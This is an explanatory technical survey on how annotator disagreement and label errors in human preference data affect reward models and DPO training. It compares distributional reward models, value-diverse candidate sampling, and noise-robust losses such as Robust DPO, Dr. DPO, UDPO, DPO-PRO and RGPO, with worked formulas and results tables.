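Ideally, a reward model would score two replies far apart when people agree on which is better and close together when they disagree. To see whether standard models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, using the majority's choice for each pair in one version and every annotator's choice in another. They then measured the probability that each model assigned to the reply it scored higher in MultiPref pairs it had not been trained on.

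| Annotators' judgements | Trained on majority choice | Trained on every choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Split | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Split, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The model trained on majority choices favoured one reply as strongly when people split as when they agreed. This is unsurprising, since a three-to-one split gets the same majority label as a unanimous vote. The other model was also trained on the dissenting votes, but they weakened its preferences on every pair, including those on which annotators agreed. Its preferences roughly reflected how much people disagreed overall, but not which pairs they disagreed on. In HelpSteer2, the majority-trained model's preferences were slightly weaker on split pairs (0.72) than on agreed ones (0.75).

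Reinforcement learning would then push a chatbot towards the majority's reply about as hard in both cases. A single score also can't show whether annotators are split, even when the model predicts votes perfectly. A and B should get equal scores if half the annotators love A and half love B, and also if everyone finds them equally good.

Language models used as judges have a similar problem. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that split annotators and 73.1% of those they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues also used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that relies on an AI judge. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost five times.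 Such a judge could also mark down the chatbot that asked the baker about her kitchen.

### Rewards as distributions

Zhang and colleagues' alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each reply. Their main version gives reply A an average score μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A, a measure of how widely people's opinions of it are spread. The difference between the scores of two replies then follows a normal distribution:

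r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

The term with ρ accounts for people judging similar replies alike, and the researchers estimate it during training from the share of ties. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference for A, and anything larger means a significant preference for A. The same cutoffs with negative signs apply to preferences for B. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences match those in the annotators' labels.

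For example, suppose A averages 1, B averages 0, and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will prefer A, 22% will call a tie and 2% will prefer B. If both are 2, the model predicts a real split even though the averages are the same, with 43% significantly preferring A and 19% significantly preferring B.

For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a model to predict how many annotators would give a reply each score from 1 to 5. They called a reply divisive if the model gave high probabilities to both 1 and 5.

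To test whether a model can detect splits, the researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of division.

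| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority choice | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every choice | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread, trained only on who won | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Average and spread, trained on all labels | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved on the best Bradley-Terry model by 0.16 in each dataset. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred reply about as accurately as Bradley-Terry did, at about 66%. But with an AUROC of 0.615, it still ranks a split pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order almost 40% of the time. That may be enough to choose pairs for more annotation, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a particular dispute is legitimate.

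The third row shows the value of recording how strongly people prefer a reply. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why choices alone give so little information about spread. When the two scores are independent, the predicted probability of choosing A is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal curve. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves this unchanged. A model trained only on winners therefore learns about the ratio of gap to spread, not about either one by itself. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the fixed boundaries between ties, slight preferences and significant ones help to set the scale.

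Fang and colleagues set the scale with two extra labels per reply, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Without these labels, their model with averages and spreads performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. Adding them raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1% after training on MultiPref. But the labels came from an outside reward model or an AI judge, so some of the gain may come from this added information about quality rather than from a better account of disagreement. On a test based on human preferences, one version scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for plain Bradley-Terry.

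An average and a spread also cannot show that raters split into two opposing camps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that 28% of replies in HelpSteer2 had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters. Their model generates 32 scores per reply, each refined from random noise, so the scores can form several peaks. They did so for 63% of the replies that had received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were at most one point apart, which is a high rate of false alarms. The human clusters are uncertain too, because a gap can easily arise by chance with only three to five ratings per reply.

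Developers can use the spread in a reply's scores when choosing among replies. Wang, He and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each reply's average score before picking the best, which improved accuracy by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. The gain is tiny, and using the rule is a choice about values, because it favours a reply that nobody minds over one that many people love and some dislike.

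### Candidates that hide differences

Annotators can only disagree about the replies they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both replies shown are secular, a believer and an atheist may both choose the warmer one, and adding more annotators would not reveal that they wanted different kinds of reply.

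Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how common this is in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The team, based mainly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose among four replies. One was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to represent opposite ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them.

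Their main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrasts secular and rational values with traditional and religious ones, and the other contrasts self-expression (including personal autonomy and tolerance) with survival (economic and physical security). The researchers scored secular replies 1, balanced ones 0.5 and traditional ones 0, then averaged the scores of each person's chosen replies. They scored self-expression against survival in the same way.

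They then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular and self-expressive side, while people's scores varied widely within every country. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

The main analysis leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama reply, so the figure doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. American participants picked that reply 61% of the time and Indian participants 35%. The researchers excluded it because it usually leaned secular or self-expressive, and including it would have given those values two of the four options. They note that many people still scored on the survival side with it included.

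The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension if evenly divided. For a typical American, fewer than three of the seven would remain. Someone who made three choices at random would have a 37% chance of averaging 0.33 or less, which would look fairly traditional. Each model's score averages over all the relevant prompts, so it varies less by chance. The survey is good evidence that people often choose traditional or security-minded replies when they can, but it probably overstates how much individuals' settled values differ.

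#### Deliberately varied replies

Developers usually create candidate replies by temperature sampling, which means running a model several times with some randomness in its word choice. The replies differ in wording but may express the same values. Averaged across models, a set of four such replies included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time and one expressing survival-oriented values 30% of the time.

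Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead had one model write all four replies together and told it that the replies should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the researchers named neither in the instruction.

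They tested the effect on training with opening prompts from PRISM. For each prompt they used candidates from one model at random, the original candidates from 21 models, or deliberately varied candidates from one model. GPT-4o then labelled as preferred the reply that best expressed a chosen value. The researchers tried to teach this preference to two Llama models by four methods:

- **Prompting** put ten examples of preferred replies in the model's instructions.
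- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained the model to imitate preferred replies.
- **DPO** followed supervised fine-tuning and used the rejected replies as well.
- **GRPO**, a form of reinforcement learning, also followed supervised fine-tuning and rewarded new replies that the judge considered closer to the chosen value.

The table shows how often the smaller adapted model, with 8 billion parameters, beat the original at expressing traditional values. A result of 50% means no change.

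| Method | One model, random | 21 models, random | One model, varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| GRPO | 51% | 58% | 83% |

Training with random candidates had little effect, even when the candidates came from 21 models. Varied candidates from one model made a large difference to every method except prompting. The size of the gain depended on the value. DPO reached 70% for secular values, which the models already tended to express, and 96% for self-expression. When the researchers prompted the smaller model towards survival values, it won 43% of comparisons with varied candidates and 49% with candidates from 21 models, an exception to their claim that varied candidates helped every method with every value.

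GPT-4o, rather than people, provided the preferences in this experiment. It applied one value throughout and also evaluated the trained models. The results show that similar candidates can prevent a model from learning a preference, even when the labels are consistent. The experiment didn't test how well a model would learn from people who care about several things at once.

The researchers used varied candidate responses to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Conversations last two to four turns, and annotators explained many of their choices in writing. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which allows closer study of individual disputes than MultiPref does. The researchers told annotators to rely only on their own opinions, not on what the company or others might value. Agreement may well be lower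 in a dataset like this because the responses give people more to disagree about, so a low kappa would not by itself indicate careless work.

### Error or difference in a single pair

Treating disagreement as error is most justified when a fact settles the matter. The baker will be at work at ten, so an annotator who chooses reply B because they think its schedule suits the baker is mistaken. Another annotator might recognize that the schedule is bad but still prefer B for its fuller explanation, which could be a matter of priorities. Both annotators give the same label, so a majority vote cannot distinguish the two cases.

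Asking the same annotators again would separate firm differences from inconsistency, but it would not fully explain either. Stable choices rule out random error but could still reflect a lasting misunderstanding, while unstable ones could come from carelessness or from non-attitudes, where the annotator has no real preference.

Reasons can reveal the misunderstanding. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a procedure for a different task, judging whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Annotators explain their labels, then check their own and others' explanations. A label counts as an error if the person who gave it no longer accepts the reasoning behind it. In the baker example, someone who chose B would reread the baker's second message and judge whether "the schedule suits her" still seems right. The method depends on people admitting mistakes, and it would miss an error that everyone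 repeats.

Researchers can also ask about the replies' qualities separately from the overall choice. In Cao, Liu and colleagues' *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people judged 21 pairs of replies on which AI judges had disagreed. Two raters chose the same winner only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed on 92.8% of questions about particular qualities, such as which reply was more detailed. If two people agree that reply A is shorter and reply B is more detailed but choose different winners, they probably give those qualities different weight. The human sample is small and hand-picked, but in a much larger comparison of AI judges, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the qualities.

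Correctness was an exception. AI judges that chose different winners agreed on which reply was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Such disagreement suggests that at least one judge is wrong, and an outside check can show which.

Records of how annotators read may help when the annotators cannot be asked again. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) suggests treating repeated rereading as a sign of low confidence and unusually fast reading as a sign of poor work. The evidence for this is limited, because annotators in its data who read less of a reply did not disagree with others more often. Reading behaviour can therefore help to decide which labels to check, but not which to delete.

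### Different readings of "helpful"

Annotators may also disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, the problem Ghafouri and colleagues raise. Two people could both want comfort after a loss and still label the replies differently, because one thinks the instructions ask for the more informative reply. A developer who mistakes this for a difference in values might build a personalised model that gives that person facts when they wanted comfort. Clearer instructions would be the right remedy.

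Asking about each quality separately doesn't fully solve this problem. Raters who agree that reply A is warmer and reply B is more informative, but disagree about which is more helpful, may have different priorities or may define "helpful" differently. To tell these apart, researchers could ask each rater which reply they would want to receive and, separately, which gives more information. If the disagreement disappears, it came from the wording.

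They could also use differential item functioning analysis, a method from educational and psychological testing that compares people from different groups who answer related questions alike. If the groups still differ consistently on one question, that question may mean different things to them. The method needs many answers from each person and several questions about the same quality, which most preference datasets lack.

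## What happens when label errors are added on purpose

Nobody knows which labels in ordinary preference data are wrong, so researchers measure the harm from wrong labels by creating errors themselves. They swap the winner and loser in a chosen share of preference pairs, train a model on the altered data, and compare it with one trained on the original labels.

### Random flips

In the simplest design, every label has the same probability e of being reversed, whatever the prompt and replies. If a share p of correct labels favours reply A, its share in the altered data is

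(1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

Suppose 80% of people prefer A and the flip rate is 20%. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the labels. The first term counts labels for A that stay the same, and the second counts labels for B that are flipped to A. With enough of these labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model would score A higher than B by log(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75, instead of log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 without the flips.

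A is still ahead, but its distance from an even split has fallen from 30 percentage points to 18. Flipping labels at a rate e multiplies this distance by 1 − 2e, so A stays ahead at any flip rate below one half.

The gap shrinks most when preferences are strong. If 99% of people prefer A, the same flip rate cuts the gap from 4.60 to 1.35. The reward model therefore loses much of the difference between a reply that most people reject and one that nearly everyone rejects.

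### Errors in one direction

Errors that favour one kind of reply can reverse a preference. Suppose 55% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but 30% of their votes are recorded for the longer one, while all votes for the longer answer are recorded correctly. The shorter answer's share is then 0.55 × 0.7 = 38.5%, and the reward gap goes from 0.20 in its favour to 0.47 against it. Collecting more labels with the same errors makes the wrong ranking more certain.

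Only 16.5% of the labels in this example are wrong. If the same number of errors were spread at random, the shorter answer would still get 53% of the votes.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give a formula that covers both cases. With an error rate of e_A for votes for A and e_B for votes for B, A's recorded share is

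(1 − e_A)p + e_B(1 − p).

Random flips are the special case in which the two rates are equal. Most experiments, including their own, test only that case.

### How DPO responds to rising error rates

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early set of measurements. The researchers trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth, so every pair had a correct label. A smaller language model wrote the replies for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering in helpful dialogues. The researchers corrupted some labels, trained the smaller model with DPO, and used the reward model to count how often its replies beat those of the starting model.

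When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly at 45%, but made it worse at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label error: random flips, mistakes that were more likely when the two replies had similar scores, and random noise added to each score before the comparison. At the same overall error rate, all three did about the same harm, so they concluded that the harm depends on the rate of errors rather than the type. But in all three, the better reply was still more likely to win, so the experiment didn't test errors that make the worse reply the more likely winner.

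The type of error did matter when it came to removing bad labels. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score helped against the two kinds of error that concentrate on close pairs, even when it discarded more than half the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are just as common among clear pairs. The filter also relied on the true scores, which a developer would have to estimate.

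The paper estimates that 20–40% of labels in real preference data are wrong. That range is based on how often crowd workers disagree with experts and AI labels disagree with human ones, so it includes differences in taste as well as mistakes.

### Robust DPO and its corrected loss

If developers know the flip rate, they can correct for it. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the ordinary DPO loss, written L(w, l) when the label names w as the winner and l as the loser. L(l, w) is the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. Their corrected loss is

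[(1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e).

Suppose A is the true winner. With probability 1 − e the label is right, and the corrected loss is

[(1 − e) L(A, B) − e L(B, A)] / (1 − 2e).

The label is wrong with probability e, in which case A and B swap places in this expression. When the two cases are weighted by their probabilities and added, the L(B, A) terms cancel, because −e(1 − e) + e(1 − e) = 0. The coefficient of L(A, B) is (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, which cancels the denominator and leaves L(A, B), the loss for the correct label. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean data.

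For example, suppose e is 20% and the model scores A above B by 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a reversed one. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Their weighted average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31.

Robust DPO adds e / (1 − 2e) to the weight of every pair, without identifying which labels are wrong. This increases the influence of wrong labels too, but correct labels outnumber them. The table shows the weights for the same example. It includes conservative DPO, an earlier remedy from the developers of DPO that trains the model towards a softened label, here 80% for the winner and 20% for the loser.

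| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a reversed label | Net push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.27 |

Robust DPO restores the push towards A to 0.27, the value DPO would give with clean labels. Conservative DPO pushes the wrong way because its target gap is only 0.75. Softening the labels further weakens a preference that the flips had already weakened.

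#### Why the flip rate must be known

Developers cannot determine the flip rate from the labels alone. If 68% of the labels favor A, 80% of people may prefer A with 20% of labels flipped, or 68% may prefer A with none flipped. If developers assume too high a rate, the L(B, A) terms no longer cancel, and the loss can keep falling as the model's two scores move further apart.

The flip rate must also be below one half. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information about preferences, and the formula divides by zero. Above one half, most labels are wrong, and a flip rate of 70% looks the same in the data as a rate of 30% with everyone's preferences reversed.

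Even a perfect correction for label errors cannot restore the information lost to them. Under simplifying assumptions, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that when a fraction e of labels is flipped, robust DPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%, which fits the steep losses that Gao and colleagues saw above 40%.

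In the main experiment, a small model learned to write positive film reviews from preference labels, 40% of which had been flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores. Robust DPO reached an average score of 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels, while DPO with flipped labels reached 0.88. The test was favourable because the researchers knew the flip rate and had kept only pairs with a clear difference in score.

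They also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, whose true error rate is unknown. Of the four assumed error rates they tried, 10% worked best, with robust DPO improving a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO. This result doesn't show that 10% of Anthropic's labels are wrong, because the assumed rate also changes how strongly every pair affects training.

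### Methods for unknown flip rates

#### Dr. DPO

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which needs no estimate of the flip rate. It gives each pair an extra weight, by default in proportion to the probability that the model already assigns to the pair's label. If the model correctly scores A above B by 1, a correct label gets an extra weight of 0.73 and a reversed one 0.27. DPO's own weights are 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the reversed one. Multiplying the two weights gives the same product for both labels, so training favours the more common one.

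The drawback is that a genuine minority preference looks the same as label errors. If annotators split 60–40 over taste, DPO stops widening the gap between the two responses once it predicts a 60% preference, but Dr. DPO at its default setting would keep widening it in the majority's favour.

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's comparisons. Flipping 40% of the labels reduced the share of test pairs ranked correctly from 63.6% to 55.2% for DPO and from 66.2% to 58.8% for Dr. DPO. But when GPT-4 compared Dr. DPO's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% to 61.7% with the flips. The flips are unlikely to have improved the model, so small differences in win rate between methods should be interpreted cautiously.

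#### UDPO

The method of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, called UDPO, requires only an upper limit on the flip rate. Apart from a constant, its loss is

−log[ (1 − e) sigmoid(d) + e sigmoid(−d) ],

where d is the model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the loser. DPO's loss grows without limit as the model contradicts a label more strongly, but this one levels off. If the model ranks a pair against its label by 4 points and e is 20%, the pair's weight is 0.05, compared with 0.98 in DPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered an equivalent loss and objected that its average differs from the clean loss. With enough data and the right flip rate, though, both losses lead to the correct preference.

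Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, but they assume that everyone would choose the same reply if nobody made mistakes. Suppose instead that 70% of people prefer A and every label is correct. A developer who assumes that 20% of labels are flipped would get a model that predicts an 83% preference for A, and one who assumes 30% would get a model that predicts that everyone prefers A.

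They compared six loss functions by training two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 1.7B, on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. IPO, one of the six, resembles DPO but aims for a fixed score gap instead of an ever wider one. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained model to its starting version, averaged over both models and both tasks.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
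|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77% | 70% | 60% |
| Conservative DPO | 74% | 68% | 60% |
| IPO | 81% | 79% | 70% |
| Robust DPO | 84% | 80% | 75% |
| Dr. DPO | 85% | 83% | 76% |
| UDPO | 86% | 85% | 77% |

DPO's results match the earlier pattern. Performance drops more from 20% to 40% flipped labels than from 0% to 20%, and some benefit remains at 40%. The corrected methods are well ahead of DPO even with no added flips. They may be repairing errors that were already in the human labels, or they may train these models better for some other reason. This comparison can't show which.

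In one case from the same paper, a reward model trained on very noisy labels did more harm than good. The researchers used reward models to pick the best of 20 replies. After 40% of the labels were deliberately flipped, an ordinary reward model built on Qwen picked replies that beat the starting model's default reply in only 43.9% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogues, so using the default reply would have been better.

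#### Learned weights

Qu and colleagues train a small network to weight each pair of replies using the model's scores for them. They have no labels known to be correct to guide the weighting, so they translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the network so that the model ranks the replies the same way for both versions. But a model that always favours the longer reply would pass this test.

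With 20% of labels flipped on Reddit summaries, the network gave unflipped pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On Anthropic's dialogues with 40% flipped, they were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups. The trained model still won 41% of its comparisons with DPO in that setting and lost 17%, which was about as good as the results for robust DPO and Dr. DPO. Most of that gain must have come from something other than detecting wrong labels.

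### DPO-PRO and majority-wrong labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, take a more cautious approach. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the share of people who prefer A, then shifts it against the model's current view by up to

√(ρ q(1 − q)),

where ρ sets the degree of caution. If q is 80%, ρ is 0.03 and the model favours A, training aims for 73%. If q is 52%, the target drops to 43%, which pulls the model back towards indifference. DPO-PRO thus discourages confidence on close pairs in particular.

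The researchers tested it on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general instructions, and used a reward model to supply the true preferences. They called a 30% flip rate low noise and a 60% flip rate high noise. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's reply to the dataset's preferred reply.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
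| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO did slightly worse than DPO at the lower flip rate and slightly better at the higher one, 60%. At 60%, most labels are wrong, so a method can do better just by learning less from them. This would explain both DPO-PRO's small lead and why Dr. DPO, which reinforces whatever most labels support, fell from first place to last. The result at 60% is therefore weak evidence about datasets in which most labels are right.

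In a second experiment, added errors appeared to help. Kim and colleagues trained a model to write scoring rules that decide which mothers in a health programme should receive phone calls. When they flipped 30% of the labels, DPO's average result, measured against human-designed rules, rose from 5,465 to 5,707. All the other trained methods improved too. The researchers suggest that the flips kept the models from overfitting a small dataset whose AI-generated labels were already unreliable. However, DPO's win rate as scored by an AI judge fell from 15.4% to 13.8%.

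### Conflicting results for IPO and label smoothing

Studies disagree about whether IPO tolerates label errors better than DPO. Wang and colleagues found that IPO did clearly better. Qu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels on Reddit summaries and found that IPO won 10% of its comparisons with DPO and lost about half. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, so some of the conflict may come from settings rather than the loss functions.

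Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, also conclude that IPO tolerates label errors better than DPO. They study errors made by a classifier, which are more realistic than random flips. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity for 500 labelled pairs, then used it to label up to 50,000 more. On Anthropic's data, its labels matched the originals only 57–62% of the time. IPO models trained on these labels won or tied 55–94% of comparisons with IPO models trained on the original labels, depending on the model. For DPO, the range was 33–39%.

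As a control, the researchers also trained models on completely random labels. Across three datasets and five models, DPO did better with the classifier's labels than with random ones in 13 of 15 comparisons, but IPO did so in only 3. This suggests that IPO loses little when labels get worse because it gains little from good labels, rather than because it tolerates errors.

Softening the labels, as conservative DPO does, brought little or no benefit in most of the random-flip experiments, but it did help DPO when the labels came from the classifier. In tests on one very small model, Galatolo and Beloucif found that with strong softening, DPO lost 33% of comparisons against a model trained on the original labels, down from 63%, mostly because more comparisons ended in ties.

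### How human errors differ from random flips

People make more mistakes on close pairs, and their mistakes often favour the same kind of reply. For example, annotators who skip the baker's second message will tend to choose the longer reply, B. Some annotators also make more errors than others, and some methods use this by estimating each person's reliability. Random flips have none of these patterns, so a method that still works when 40% of labels are flipped at random may fail with far fewer errors if they all favour long replies.

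Another problem is that human preference data already contains errors before any flips are added, as both Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose 20% of the original labels are wrong. Flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the error rate only to 32%, because some flips correct existing errors, and flipping 40% raises it to 44%. An experiment described as covering 0–40% noise would then cover 20–44%, and it would not show how much a developer could gain by removing the original errors.

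Researchers can avoid this problem by letting a model define the correct labels, as Gao and colleagues did. But labels from a model that gives each reply a single score don't reflect differences in taste, so these experiments can't show whether a method treats legitimate disagreement as error.

The experiments also reverse judgements of single replies or summaries, and several test only single-turn dialogue. They don't show how errors affect training when each label covers a whole conversation and one wrong label could apply to every turn.

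## Training on real annotations: filtering, weighting and choosing annotators

Developers who can't tell which labels are wrong can still look for patterns in the votes, recruit annotators more carefully, give them better tools, or have AI models do the judging.

### Estimating annotators and labels together

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, even if one is usually right and another is guessing. Giving more weight to the more accurate annotator would help us find the right labels, but we would need those labels to measure accuracy.

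*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates annotators' reliability and the true answers together, using a technique that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), treats every judgement as a vote for reply A, a vote for reply B or a tie, and assumes that each pair of replies has one true answer among these three options.

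A table of nine probabilities describes each annotator j. The entry C_j(t, k) is the chance that this person votes k when the true answer is t. Someone who avoids committing, for instance, would have high probabilities of voting for a tie whatever the truth. The method also estimates π(t), the share of pairs with each true answer. From initial guesses, it repeats two steps:

1. **Estimate the labels.** The probability that a pair's true answer is t is proportional to π(t) multiplied by C_j(t, vote of j) for every annotator who judged the pair.
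2. **Re-estimate the annotators.** C_j(t, k) becomes the share of k votes among the pairs that annotator j judged, counting each pair in proportion to its current probability of having the true answer t. π(t) becomes the average of those probabilities over all pairs.

Suppose Ana votes for A, while Ben and Carl vote for B. According to the current tables, Ana is right 90% of the time and the other two 50%, with each person's errors split evenly between the two wrong answers. A and B are each the true answer for 40% of pairs. The first step gives

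- A: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0225
- B: 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0050
- tie: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0006.

Dividing by the total makes A 80% likely, so Ana's vote outweighs the other two. In the second step, this pair mainly lowers Ben's and Carl's estimated accuracy, because each has only an 18% chance of having voted correctly on it, well below their current 50%. It also lowers Ana's slightly, since 80% is below her current 90%.

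The steps repeat until the estimates converge. An annotator's reliability is then the average of their three probabilities of voting correctly. The most probable answer becomes the pair's label, and pairs labeled as ties are left out of training.

### From votes to weights

RGPO then multiplies each remaining pair's DPO loss by a weight. If P is the share of the vote for A, with ties left out and each vote counted in proportion to the annotator's reliability, the weight is

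s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ (tanh(s / λ) + 1).

The consistency score s is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and the scaling coefficient λ controls how quickly.

With equal reliabilities and λ = 1, a 3–2 vote has P = 0.6 and s = 0.03, so its weight is 0.51. A unanimous vote has s = 1 and a weight of 0.88. In MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, a 3–1 vote would get 0.59 and a 2–2 vote 0.50. The weighting is mild, because a 3–2 pair still has 58% of the influence of a unanimous one.

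The weight can also contradict the label. In the example above, Ana's reliability is 0.9 and Ben and Carl's combined reliability is 1.0, which is almost an even split. The pair therefore gets the lowest possible weight, 0.50, although the first stage gave the answer a probability of 80%.

### Results on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and tested them on two benchmarks that use an AI judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's replies to 805 open-ended instructions with those of a 2023 version of GPT-4. It gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long replies. Arena-Hard compares replies to 500 difficult user requests with those of an earlier version of GPT-4.

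The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard. SimPO is a variant of DPO without the frozen reference model, and IPO is a variant that trains toward a fixed score gap.

| Method | MultiPref, Llama | MultiPref, Qwen | HelpSteer2, Llama | HelpSteer2, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.9% | 74.4% | 36.9% | 74.4% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 78.2% | 35.0% | 74.8% |
| DPO with RGPO | 46.6% | 77.1% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
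| SimPO | 36.1% | 82.8% | 6.1% | 56.7% |
| SimPO with RGPO | 37.6% | 85.2% | 26.1% | 64.9% |
| IPO | 51.9% | 81.3% | 40.0% | 76.4% |
| IPO with RGPO | 53.1% | 80.9% | 41.8% | 78.5% |

RGPO raised the win rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but only four of the gains were statistically significant, three of them with SimPO.

On HelpSteer2, plain DPO lowered Llama's scores on Arena-Hard and both AlpacaEval measures from where they were before preference training. Adding RGPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate above its starting point (31.8% against 30.3%), but the other two scores stayed below theirs. With SimPO, the recovery from 6.1% to 26.1% still left the model almost 11 points below its score without preference training.

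The HelpSteer2 results are also poor evidence that estimating reliability works, because the public data doesn't identify annotators. Huang and colleagues instead treated all the first ratings in the items' lists as one person's, all the second ratings as another's, and so on. They found that these positions differed in their average scores and in the score gaps between replies. But if different people gave the first rating on different items, the estimate for that position doesn't measure any one annotator's reliability. Later positions also exist only for items with more ratings, which might explain some of the differences.

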